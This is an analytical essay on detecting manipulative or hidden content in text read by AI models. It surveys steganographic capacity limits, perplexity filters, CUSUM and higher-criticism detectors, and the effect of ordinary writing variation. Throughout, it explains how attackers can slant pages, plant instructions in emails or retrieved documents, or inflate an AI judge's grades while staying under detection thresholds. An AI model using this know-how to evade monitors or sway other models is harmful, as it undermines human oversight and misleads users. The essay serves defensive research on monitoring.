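The limit on $k$ is inversely proportional to $\chi$, so an attacker can hide fewer cues if their wording is unusual. If innocent writers choose a phrase with probability $p$ and the attacker always chooses it, $\chi^2$ is $(1-p)/p$. For a phrase that innocent writers use one time in a hundred, $\chi^2$ is 99, and the 10-point limit at 10,000 places falls from 20 cues to two. If innocent writers never use the phrase, $\chi^2$ is infinite and a single use reveals the attack. Filler gives the example of a message hidden in the decimal digits of π, where the warden can detect any change by looking up the correct digits.

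The law assumes that cues keep the same strength as the text grows. In the rare/weak model, tests could work with far fewer than $\sqrt n$ cues only because the cues became stronger as the text grew.

A better monitor can lower the limit on how much an attacker can hide, but that limit still grows with the square root of the text's length. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) study a radio signal hidden under public transmissions. The monitor, called the warden, knows the protocol, timing and channel state, and subtracts everything it can predict before testing what is left. The hidden message can still grow with $\sqrt n$, and its size is proportional to the variance of the noise left after the subtraction.

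The equivalent for text is a monitor that uses context to predict word choices. Suppose that, at every place, it can predict which of the two words an innocent writer would use 90% of the time, and that the favouring word is the more likely one at half the places. The average $\chi^2$ then rises from 1 to about 4.6, and the attacker's limit at 10,000 places falls from 20 cues to about nine. Quadrupling the number of places would still double the limit.

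### Evidence from photographs

Experiments on images fit the law well. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports close agreement with the law for four detection methods. Filler reprints one result for F5, a technique for hiding data in JPEG files. For each image size, the experimenters searched for the largest message that kept the detector's error rate at a chosen level. The message size grew as the number of usable image coefficients to the power 0.53. The law predicts a power of 0.5, and hiding data at a constant rate would give 1.

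Both hiding and detection have improved a great deal since then. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, repeated the experiments with newer methods on two sets of about 10,000 photographs each. Detection was again about equally accurate across image sizes when the message grew with the square root of the image size, $n$. A slightly faster rate, $\sqrt n\log n$, seemed to fit better. Vlasov points out that nobody has a perfect hiding method or an optimal detector, so these experiments can test the law only approximately.

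The extra logarithm does not help a manipulator. It comes from coding, in which both the alterations and the choice of where to make them carry information. A receiver can decode the information in that choice, but a shopping assistant responds only to the words on the page. The manipulator does have one advantage over the prisoners, which is that a slanted adjective works without a secret key. Ker showed that the law holds only if the prisoners share a key whose length grows at least in proportion to the message.

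Text may not obey the law as closely as photographs do. The simplest proofs treat the symbols as independent. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, from 2009, extends the result to covers in which each symbol depends on the one before, and Ker conjectured that the law holds whenever such dependence fades quickly enough with distance. Dependence in writing may not fade quickly enough. An author who is cheerful on the first page is usually still cheerful on the last, so differences in tone between texts don't average out as the texts get longer.

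### Are that many cues enough?

Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that the effects of separate cues on a model's log-odds roughly add up. Suppose that each cue on a page with 10,000 places adds 0.1 to the log-odds that a shopping assistant will pick Bellwood. Twenty cues add 2, which raises the probability of that choice from 50% to 88%. In a text four times as long, 40 cues add 4, which raises it from 50% to 98%. By this calculation, an attacker with enough text could steer the assistant to almost any choice.

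But the assistant would also react to the other 9,980 places, where innocent writers favour or disfavour Bellwood by chance. If each of those words matters as much as a cue, their total push varies from page to page with a standard deviation of 10 in log-odds. On most pages, those words would settle the choice, and 20 cues would rarely reverse it. Averaged over all pages, the cues raise Bellwood's share of the choices by only about 8 points. A longer text doesn't increase this gain, because the push from the cues and the chance variation both grow with $\sqrt n$.

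Eight points may be enough for a company that sells to a million shoppers, but they don't help much if someone needs one particular agent to approve one payment.

A reader that instead forms an impression from a document's average tone would react to the share of slanted words, which falls as the text grows, so long texts would be the safest. A reader may also use only part of the document. If only 100 of the 10,000 places concern grinders and all 20 cues are among them, the assistant in effect reads the original grinder page, with 60% favouring words. The excess is two standard deviations when counted over those 100 places, but only 0.2 over the whole document. A monitor should therefore test the passages relevant to the target's decision as well as the full text.

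All these limits assume a monitor that is given the direction of each cue's effect. If the monitor must use an omnibus test instead, an attacker can hide a total slant that grows as $n^{3/4}$ rather than $n^{1/2}$. For 10,000 scores, that is ten times as much slant, ignoring constants.

### Hiding at a constant rate

The law applies only if altered text has a different distribution from innocent text. Steganographers call a method perfectly secure if the two distributions are identical. The relative entropy between them is then zero at any length, and the hidden message can grow in proportion to the text.

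In the simplest example, a writer chooses between two equally common words at each of 100 places on a page. An innocent writer's choices look like a series of fair coin tosses, and so do the bits of an encrypted message. If an attacker uses those bits to choose the words, the page carries 100 hidden bits and no test can detect them. Doubling the length of the page doubles the number of hidden bits to 200.

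Wang and Moulin prove that a constant rate is possible more generally, even when the sender has to start from an existing text and can make only limited changes to it. They assume that the symbols are independent draws from a known distribution. Their code preserves how many times each symbol appears, and a secret shuffle, known only to the sender and receiver, makes every ordering of those symbols equally likely. The same is true of innocent text, so the altered text has exactly the same distribution.

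This method hides a message without slanting the text. The page with 100 hidden bits still uses the favouring word about half the time, so an assistant without the key has no more reason to pick Bellwood than after reading an innocent page. Perfect security helps an attacker whose target already holds the key, for example because somebody tampered with the model. The text could then carry detailed instructions that a monitor without the key could not detect with any statistical test.

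### Can anyone know the distribution of natural language?

The guarantee depends on knowing exactly how innocent text is distributed. Wang and Moulin call their assumption of independent symbols a simplifying approximation. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, state that no one ever perfectly knows the true statistical model of digital media, so every practical scheme is imperfect and subject to the square-root law. According to the 2009 work on Markov covers, probably no one will ever build a perfectly secure system for complex covers.

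Filler recounts a distinction by the computer scientist Rainer Böhme between artificial covers, which come from a mathematical formula, and empirical covers, which record something in the world. The distribution of empirical covers may be impossible to know, even in principle. Human writing is an empirical cover, so no one can list the probabilities of all the pages a person might have written about coffee grinders.

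Text from a language model, however, is an artificial cover. Anyone who runs the model can see the probability of every token, and the Gumbel-max watermark uses those probabilities to hide a signal. If a monitor's baseline for innocent text is the output of a known model, an attacker with the same model can match that distribution exactly. The pessimism about perfect security was reasonable for photographs in 2009, but it doesn't apply to a web where language models write many of the innocent pages.

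An attacker who imitates human writing inevitably makes some error, and the error accumulates as the text grows. Suppose the attacker's model of innocent writing is off by a relative entropy of only 0.001 per token. Over 20 tokens the total is 0.02, the same as in the example with 20 cues. Over 10,000 tokens it is 10, and the best test would show an excess of about 4.5 standard deviations. But that test requires the true distribution of innocent writing, which the monitor doesn't have either. As Filler notes, both sides have to work from finite samples, so a monitor can exploit the attacker's errors only where its own model is better.

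Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, advise taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt", because results that allow a constant rate of hidden communication differ from it mainly in their assumptions about what is realistic. The limit can also disappear when the monitor doesn't know enough about the noise. Che and colleagues show this for a monitor who is unsure how noisy the channel is, and Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, show it for one who faces background noise that keeps changing in strength.

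A monitor may lack the computing power to find the difference between attacked and innocent texts, even when one exists. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

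## What have perplexity tests caught and missed?

A monitor never has the true distribution of innocent writing, so most experiments use a language model's probabilities instead and flag text with high perplexity. Few of the attacks in these experiments resemble the grinder page, but the results show how much detection depends on the way a test combines its evidence.

### Gibberish suffixes

In 2023 a new kind of attack on chatbots became popular. A program adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a request the chatbot would normally refuse, and keeps changing the tokens until the chatbot complies. The suffix usually ends up as gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas noted that year that such prompts tend to have high perplexity.

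*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two perplexity filters. The first flagged a prompt if its perplexity was higher than that of any plain harmful request in a standard collection. The second (windowed perplexity) split the prompt into ten-token chunks and applied the same rule to the chunk with the highest perplexity. On five open chatbots, both filters caught about 99% or more of the adversarial suffixes.

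The whole-text filter mistakenly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter 9%. For one chatbot, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues thought that turning away one innocent request in ten would be "untenable", and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* explains why perplexity does so well against gibberish. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports almost perfect separation between 128 gibberish strings and real users' questions, and notes that perplexity is the optimal statistic for distinguishing uniformly random tokens from a language model's own text. This follows from the likelihood ratio. If an attacker picks each of $N$ tokens at random from a vocabulary of $V$, every string has the same probability under attack, $V^{-N}$.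 The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{V^{-N}}{\prod_{i} p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}=\exp\big(N(\bar s-\log V)\big),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average surprise per token. Among texts of the same length, ranking by perplexity is the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random tokens have an average surprise of at least 10.8, or a perplexity of at least 50,000, while ordinary prose might have a perplexity of 20. Appending 20 random tokens to a 30-token request raises the perplexity of the whole prompt from 20 to about 460. Appending them to a 1,000-token page raises it only from 20 to 23, so a monitor that averages over the page would probably miss them. A ten-token window inside the suffix would still have a perplexity of about 50,000.

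Perplexity rises for anything unexpected, whether or not it changes the meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives examples scored with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, but misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

Jain and colleagues also tested an attack program that optimized for low perplexity. It got past the whole-text filter almost every time, but the windowed filter caught about 80% of its suffixes, and putting more weight on low perplexity soon made the suffixes stop working. They suspected that these failures might only reflect the weakness of the attack programs of the day, and later programs did produce fluent suffixes.

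### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Shi and colleagues included a perplexity filter in their tests of Gemini against planted instructions. One attack method added tokens that look random to a person, and two others wrote readable English. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter caught 75% of the unreadable attacks but none from one of the readable methods, while flagging at most 1% of innocent emails. Averaging over windows of 20 tokens raised detection of the unreadable attacks to 81% with no false positives and to about 90% with a 1% false positive rate.

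The filter gave almost no protection to Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues measured how often the best readable and unreadable attacks made the model leak a user's passport number. With the filter set to a 1% false positive rate, the readable attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, down from 100% without any defence, and the unreadable one 97.8%, down from 98.6%. A filter can catch most unreadable attacks and still give little protection, because an attacker needs only one that gets through.

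Perplexity tests have also done poorly against documents planted in a database that a model searches before answering. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) found that a threshold low enough to catch most planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones, probably because GPT-4 had written part of each planted text. However, the result is hard to interpret because the paper names cl100k_base as the model behind its perplexity scores. That is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign them probabilities.

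*Someone Hid It* (2026) provides clearer evidence. Its attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but most altered documents still scored below the 100 highest in a collection of about 50,000, and none scored highest. The paper concludes that perplexity is ineffective against the attack. However, flagging 100 documents in 50,000 means a false positive rate of only 0.2%, and a monitor that could tolerate 5% might have caught more. A monitor with the original documents could also have detected the increase in perplexity.

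### Persuading a judge

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and an attacker may want to raise the grade without improving the answer. This attack is closer to the grinder page than a planted command is, because the attacker is trying to sway a judgment.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found phrases of a few words that raise a model's grade for almost any text they are added to. They tested whether whole-text perplexity could detect these phrases and called it "fairly effective". Its best F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of power and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that contain an attack. Half of the test texts had been attacked, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 0.67. At the threshold with the best F1, perplexity caught 99% of attacked texts in the worst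 case, but also flagged about 85% of clean ones. In the best case, it caught 85% of attacked texts and flagged about 23% of clean ones.

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, studied a subtler attack. They trained a model to write hidden instructions for a second model, so that its answers got higher grades from a third model acting as judge. The attack added nothing to the finished answers. For Command R7B, a small Cohere model, the average grade rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10. People who rated the answers without knowing which were which gave both kinds about 6.2, and accuracy on maths and reasoning questions didn't improve. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judge was responding to a neater layout, with labelled paragraphs and clear headings. The influence was therefore spread through the whole answer, like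 the slant in the grinder page.

In one study, 16 people who knew about the possible attacks were asked to say which answers had been manipulated. The study also used a perplexity test with a ten-token window and a false positive rate of at most 5%, and included five cruder attacks for comparison.

| Answers | Flagged by people | Flagged by windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Not manipulated | 12% | up to 5% |
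| Written under hidden instructions | 14% | 10% |
| Lengthened without being improved | 49% | 9% |
| With a claim that most people would give top marks | 100% | 7% |
| With an invented book citation | 96% | 12% |
| Followed by a request to polish it and a polished version | 95% | 34% |
| With one of the phrases found by Raina and colleagues | 97% | 96% |

Neither people nor perplexity could reliably identify the answers written under hidden instructions. The human figures are imprecise because reviewers judged only 400 answers, apparently split among seven conditions, or about 57 each. The difference between 14% and 12% would then be about one answer, so the reviewers may have been slightly better than chance or no better at all.

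The citation and the claim of popularity show that perplexity has little to do with persuasion. People spotted nearly all of these insertions, but the perplexity test missed about nine in ten because the sentences are fluent and only their purpose is suspicious. The last row shows the benefit of measuring perplexity over a short window. A phrase of a few odd words raises the average over ten tokens much more than the average over the whole text, which Raina and colleagues had used.

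### Adding up a sustained shift

A window works best when it is about as long as the suspicious passage. A much longer window mixes the passage with innocent text, and a much shorter one leaves out most of the evidence. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, does not require choosing a window length. It keeps a running total that rises when scores are high, falls when they are low, and starts again whenever it reaches zero.

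Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, used CUSUM to look for fluent attack suffixes. Their score for each position in the text is its entropy, which is the surprise that the model expects, on average, from the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The entropy is low after "the United States of", because one continuation is nearly certain, and is usually higher at the start of a sentence. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observed that attack suffixes often keep entropy raised for many tokens, even when the perplexity of the whole prompt looks normal.

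The test needs to know what entropy is normal. For this it uses the system prompt, which stays the same for every user. The detector takes the median entropy of the system prompt, $\mu_0$, and an estimate of the standard deviation, $\sigma_0$, that a few extreme values can't distort. It then converts each entropy in the user's message into a standard score, $Z_t=(H_t-\mu_0)/\sigma_0$, and updates the running total:

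$$W_t=\max\{0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k\},\qquad W_0=0.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It subtracts the constant $k$, called the slack, at every token so that small upward drifts don't accumulate. In the main experiments, $k$ is zero.

Here is an invented run with $k=0$ and $h=4$:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score $Z_t$ | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
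| Running total $W_t$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The alarm comes at token 9, although no token scores above 1.2. The total last returned to zero at token 4, so the estimated start of the suffix is token 5. The test is directed, since it detects only raised entropy, but it doesn't require specifying in advance where the rise begins or how long it lasts.

### How well CUSUM did

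Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five attack methods, some of which are designed to produce fluent text. They compared these with 1,012 innocent prompts from two collections of questions and instructions, chosen so that their perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. The next table gives each test's AUROC, which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random innocent prompt (0.5 is chance).

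| Model supplying the probabilities | Whole-text perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | Entropy CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The first column doesn't show how well perplexity would work in practice, because the researchers selected the innocent prompts to make it fail. The useful comparison is between the other two columns. CUSUM clearly beats windowed perplexity on three models, and on the other three the two are about level or windowed perplexity is slightly ahead.

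The advantage comes more from adding up scores across tokens than from using entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran CUSUM, which keeps a running total, on the surprise of each token, the quantity used to calculate perplexity. This raised the AUROC from 0.88 with entropy to 0.92. The same token scores gave an AUROC of 0.78 when the test used only the most surprising token and 0.46 when it averaged them over the prompt.

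On LLaMA-2-7B, the entropy version of CUSUM raised 79.6% of its alarms inside an attack suffix and the other 20.4% on innocent prompts, so none were in the request before a suffix. For windowed perplexity, only 17% to 46% of alarms were entirely inside a suffix, partly because many windows straddled the start of the suffix.

These shares, together with an F1 of 0.82, imply that CUSUM caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts, which is far too many false alarms for a monitor that blocks text. If 4% of prompts were attacks, only about one in seven flagged prompts would be an attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore also tested CUSUM as a lightweight first stage ahead of LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, sending only the higher-scoring prompts to the classifier cut its work by 42% and left the F1 score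 about the same.

### Is it measuring length?

Some of CUSUM's success may come from differences in prompt length. With a slack of zero, the running total on benign text behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero, and its highest point grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Longer prompts therefore tend to score higher even if they contain no attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched benign and attacked prompts by perplexity, but they don't mention matching them by length. An attacked prompt consists of a request plus a suffix, so it could easily be longer than an ordinary question.

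The results for different slacks fit this explanation. A slack of −0.5 adds half a standard deviation to the total at every token, whatever the text contains, so longer prompts get a higher total. It gave the best average AUROC across the six models, 0.89. A slack of +0.5, which suppresses slow drifts, gave 0.83, the same as windowed perplexity. But a positive slack also removes some of the evidence from weak but genuine shifts, so these results don't prove the explanation. Repeating the comparison with prompts of equal length would settle the question.

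In a monitor that reads web pages, a threshold that suits short questions would flag many harmless long documents. The monitor would need either a positive slack or a threshold that depends on length.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested attack methods they had left out when choosing the threshold. With a slack of zero, CUSUM's average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, and windowed perplexity scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher. With a slack of −0.5, CUSUM scored higher by about the same amount. The comparison slightly favours windowed perplexity because it uses whichever window size scored best in each test.

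The low F1 scores are compatible with good detection because each of these tests compared 100 to 312 examples of a single attack method with all 1,012 innocent prompts. If the detector still caught 84% of attacks and flagged 22% of innocent prompts, its F1 with 200 attacks would be only about 0.57. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks, stayed near 0.9 for both tests at the slack of −0.5, though CUSUM's advantage largely disappeared.

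### Scattered sentences

CUSUM works best when the suspicious tokens are close together. Suppose 40 tokens in a 1,000-token page each score one standard deviation too high, adding 40 to the total. Chance variation is about 6 over the stretch they occupy if they are adjacent, but about 32 over the whole page if they are spread across it.

According to the theory, the test to use for rare, scattered evidence is higher criticism, which looks for an excess of small p-values. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, applied it to real writing to decide whether a language model had written an entire article or a person had changed a few of its sentences. Here the untouched articles are the innocent ones, and the edited sentences stand in for the cues.

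The procedure calculates the perplexity of each sentence with a small language model. It then gives the sentence a p-value, which is the share of same-length sentences in untouched articles with perplexity at least as high. Higher criticism combines the p-values into one score for the article, using only cut-offs within the smallest quarter of them. If the score passes a threshold, the program reports that someone has edited the article and lists the sentences with p-values at or below the best cut-off as suspect.

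The method compares sentences of equal length because later words in a sentence are easier to predict, so long sentences tend to have lower perplexity. Without this adjustment, many short sentences would look suspicious. The method leaves out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, for which Kashtan and Kipnis found perplexity useless, and uses only the first 50 tokens of very long ones. It doesn't correct for a sentence's position in its paragraph, although the first sentence tends to have higher perplexity than the rest.

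To measure power, Kashtan and Kipnis inserted human-written sentences at random places in machine-written articles on the same topics. They tested encyclopaedia introductions, news stories and scientific abstracts, and used untouched articles to set the false positive rate at 5%. The test had some power even in 50-sentence articles with only 10% human sentences. Power rose with article length and the share of human sentences, and varied with the type of text.

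Five human sentences in an article of 50 are sparse cues, because five is below the square root of 50, which is about 7. But if the share stays at 10%, longer articles soon move into the dense range. An article of 200 sentences has 20 human ones, and the square root of 200 is about 14. Adding up the scores would also work better as articles get longer, so the rise in power with length is not specific evidence for higher criticism. Kashtan and Kipnis themselves suggest Fisher's method for heavily edited articles.

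One test compared higher criticism with other methods on about 1,000 encyclopaedia-style articles by GPT-3.5, with sentences from the real Wikipedia entries added under the right headings. Higher criticism was more accurate than using the smallest p-value alone, and it clearly beat a classifier trained on numerical summaries of whole articles. Classifiers based on word frequencies didn't work at all.

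### Eighteen edited biographies

In the most realistic experiment, which was also the smallest, ChatGPT wrote biographies of 18 authors, each 51 to 80 sentences long. A human editor then added, removed or rewrote sentences, and edited sentences made up 10% to 29% of each article. Kashtan and Kipnis applied the test at a false positive rate of 5%, using perplexities from two different models.

| Model | Edited articles detected | Untouched articles flagged |
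|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2, from Microsoft | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Phi-2 looks twice as good, but three of its 12 detections are articles, on Camus, Kafka and Simenon, that it also flagged without the edits. The edits therefore changed the verdict for only nine articles. Three false alarms in 18 untouched articles is more than the intended 5%, though a correctly set test would produce at least three about one time in 17.

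With GPT-2, the threshold was probably too strict. The p-values of the untouched articles averaged 0.67, when they should have averaged about 0.5 with a correctly set threshold. Kashtan and Kipnis set the threshold by simulating independent p-values, but they recommend using complete untouched articles where enough are available, because neighbouring sentences are not independent.

With both models, all 18 edited articles scored higher than their untouched versions. But scores varied so much among the untouched articles that a single threshold missed many of the edited ones. A monitor that kept an earlier version of a page could use the change in score, but most monitors process a page only once.

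In this experiment, checking sentences one at a time found no significant p-values in any article after the usual correction for the number of sentences. This is partly because Kashtan and Kipnis had only about 100 untouched sentences to compare with for most sentence lengths, so p-values at those lengths could not be smaller than about 0.01. In an article of 60 sentences, the correction multiplies that minimum by 60, giving 0.6. Higher criticism doesn't need any single p-value to be extreme.

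### Surprising words and slanted words

The grinder page differs from all these tests in important ways. The attacks used to test CUSUM are unbroken suffixes, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks hidden in retrieved documents to future work. The edits used to test higher criticism are scattered, but they are human sentences in machine-written text, and nobody wrote or chose them to persuade a reader. Kashtan and Kipnis expect much of their analysis to apply to machine text hidden in human writing, but they didn't test this. They also knew which model had written the untouched articles and could collect more of its text, whereas innocent product pages come from thousands of writers.

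A more basic problem is that a slant need not be surprising. Kashtan and Kipnis give a formula, which holds under some conditions, for the average surprise of a long text. If a source $G$ writes the text and a model $P$ scores it, the average surprise per token approaches

$$H(G)+D(G\Vert P),$$

where $H(G)$ is the source's own entropy per token and $D(G\Vert P)$ is the relative entropy between the source and the model. Perplexity can separate two sources over a long text only if this sum differs between them. Two sources can write quite differently and still have the same sum.

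The grinder page is such a case. Suppose the model considers the two words at each place equally likely, and innocent writers choose them equally often. An innocent writer's choices then have an entropy of 0.693 per place and a relative entropy of zero. The slanted writer, who picks the favouring word 60% of the time, has an entropy of 0.673 and a relative entropy of 0.020. The slant lowers the entropy by exactly as much as it raises the relative entropy, so the total is still 0.693. Every word at these places has the same surprise, so a window, a running total and higher criticism cannot detect the slant from surprise, though a plain count of favouring words would still work.

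A real model will rarely give the two words exactly equal probabilities, but a small preference hardly helps detection. If the model gives the favouring word a probability of 45% at each of the 100 places, the slant adds about 2 units of surprise to the whole page. If surprise varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2.5, chance variation over 1,000 tokens is about 79 units. If the model instead gives the favouring word the higher probability, the slanted page has a lower perplexity than an unslanted one.

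Entropy reflects the slant even less directly, because the detector calculates it before it processes the next word. When a writer chooses between "solid" and "heavy", the entropy at that position is the same for either word. The choice can affect the score only by making later words easier or harder to predict.

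## Why does ordinary variation in writing hide weak signals?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the monitor knows how innocent text scores and that the scores within a text are independent of one another. Neither assumption holds for real writing, since a writer who likes warm words uses them throughout a text. This weakens detection most when a slight slant runs through a long text, which in theory should be the easiest kind to detect.

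### Words come in bursts

Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, counted words in 85,432 news stories that the Associated Press published in 1989. "Somewhat" and "boycott" each appeared about 1,000 times. If writers scattered words at random, each would have appeared in about 1,000 stories. "Somewhat" appeared in 979, but "boycott" appeared in only 676, because a story about a boycott tends to repeat the word.

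If a word were scattered at random across stories, its count per story would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The mean was 0.012 for both "somewhat" and "boycott". The variance was 0.013 for "somewhat", but it was 0.027 for "boycott" and 0.060 for "governors", which was about as common. "Boycott" showed the same pattern in all five years that Church and Gale checked.

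They put the excess down to hidden variables, such as what a story is about, who wrote it and when. In their model, each document has its own rate $\theta$ for a word, and the count varies by chance around that rate. If $\theta$ is the rate per word of text, the count in a text of $L$ words has a variance of

$$L\,\mathrm{E}[\theta]+L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term comes from chance and the second from differences between documents. Doubling a text's length doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so differences between documents dominate in long texts.

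Nobody in these studies counted "solid" or "fiddly", but how often such words appear presumably depends on the author and the product too. Genre also matters, since press releases praise things and repair manuals seldom do. Language matters as well, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that innocent prompts can have high perplexity when they are multilingual, noisy or long. Even among encyclopaedia-style articles by a single language model, Kashtan and Kipnis found that their accuracy at detecting human sentences differed significantly between five topics.

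### A limit that more text cannot remove

Suppose every token in a text has a score, and the scores vary around the text's own average with a standard deviation of 1. A slant raises every score by 0.1. Innocent texts also have different averages, because some authors are warmer than others, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.15. Measured over $n$ tokens, the slant then stands out from innocent texts by

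$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.15^2+1/n}}$$

standard deviations. The table compares this with the ideal case, in which all innocent texts have the same underlying average. The power is for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Tokens | Excess, identical averages | Power | Excess, averages varying by 0.15 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 26% | 0.55 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 94% | 0.65 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | 0.67 | 16% |

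However long the page is, the excess never passes 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. More tokens reduce the noise from individual word choices, so the monitor measures the page's average very precisely, but it still can't separate any slant in that average from the author's usual tone.

The scores of two tokens from the same text have a correlation of only 0.022, which would be easy to overlook. Yet because of it, a text of any length provides no more information than about 44 independent tokens. A monitor that set its threshold as if the scores were independent would flag 37% of innocent texts with 1,000 tokens and 46% of those with 10,000.

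Ordinary variation in writing also removes the limit set by the square-root law, under which an attacker has to slant a smaller share of a longer text to avoid detection. With this variation, an average slant of 0.038 per token keeps the gap between the monitor's power and its false positive rate below 10 percentage points at every length, so the number of cues can grow in proportion to the text.

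The figure of 0.15 is invented, and the real value depends on what the monitor measures. Church and Gale's figures imply that the standard deviation of a word's underlying rate across stories is about ten times the mean for "boycott" and roughly three times the mean for "somewhat". A monitor that scored only words like "somewhat" would have a lower floor, though it's unclear whether a text could be slanted without words like "boycott".

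### The same limit in radio

Radio engineers met this problem when they tried to detect faint transmissions. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) shows that small, unavoidable errors in a model of the noise create an "SNR wall", a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector can't work reliably however long it collects data.

Suppose the noise power could be anywhere from 9 to 11 units, and a receiver measures a total of 10.5. That could be noise alone, or 9.5 units of noise and 1 of signal. Listening for longer makes the measurement of the total more precise but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

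Radio engineers can detect weaker signals if they measure the noise. Most of it usually comes from the receiver's own amplifier, so they can briefly disconnect the antenna and measure what remains. A monitor can't observe how the same page would have read if its author had not wanted to persuade. The closest substitute is probably other text by the same author about something they have no stake in.

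The two problems differ slightly because the radio engineer knows only a range for the noise, while the monitor in the example is given the distribution of innocent averages. The monitor can therefore still do a little better than guessing, with a power of 16% at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Close to innocent, or identical to it?

Distribution testing distinguishes exact tests from tolerant ones. An exact test checks whether data come from a reference distribution or from one at least a certain distance away. A tolerant test checks whether the source is close to the reference or far from it, so small innocent differences don't count as evidence. Canonne, Jain and colleagues argue in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) that tolerance is the more realistic aim, because models are imperfect, datasets are contaminated, and nobody knows a distribution precisely.

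They also work out the cost. Suppose there are $n$ possible outcomes, such as the words in a vocabulary. The test has to accept any source within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon_1$ from the reference and detect any source beyond $\varepsilon_2$. Ignoring constant factors, it needs at least

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{n\,\max(c,\,c^2)}{\log n}$$

observations, where $c$ is $\varepsilon_1$ divided by the square of $\varepsilon_2$. The first term is the price of an exact test and the second is the price of tolerance.

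With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an exact test needs around 22,000 words of text to detect a distance of 0.1. Tolerating innocent differences of up to 0.05 adds at least 115,000 words. Tolerating differences below about 0.0045 requires no extra text, but two innocent authors surely differ by more than that. These figures are for omnibus tests, which look for any difference, and a test directed at a specific difference would need far less text.

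Allowing for ordinary variation has drawbacks, but a monitor can do it when every attacked text is further from the reference than any innocent one. But in the token example, the slant of 0.1 is smaller than the ordinary variation of 0.15, so many innocent texts lean further than a slanted text by a typical neutral author.

### Learning the null distribution from the data

One remedy is to estimate the null distribution from the data instead of assuming it. *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, a 2004 paper by the statistician Bradley Efron, proposed this for studies that run hundreds or thousands of tests at once. If most of the tests involve no real effect, the central peak of their scores shows how scores vary without one. Efron fits a normal curve to the peak and uses that curve as an "empirical null".

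His main example is a study of 1,391 patients with HIV, which tested whether each of six drugs caused mutations at each of 74 sites in the virus. In theory, the scores for drugs and sites with no effect should have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The central peak of the actual scores had a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Using this peak as the null distribution reduced the number of interesting results from 53 to 35.

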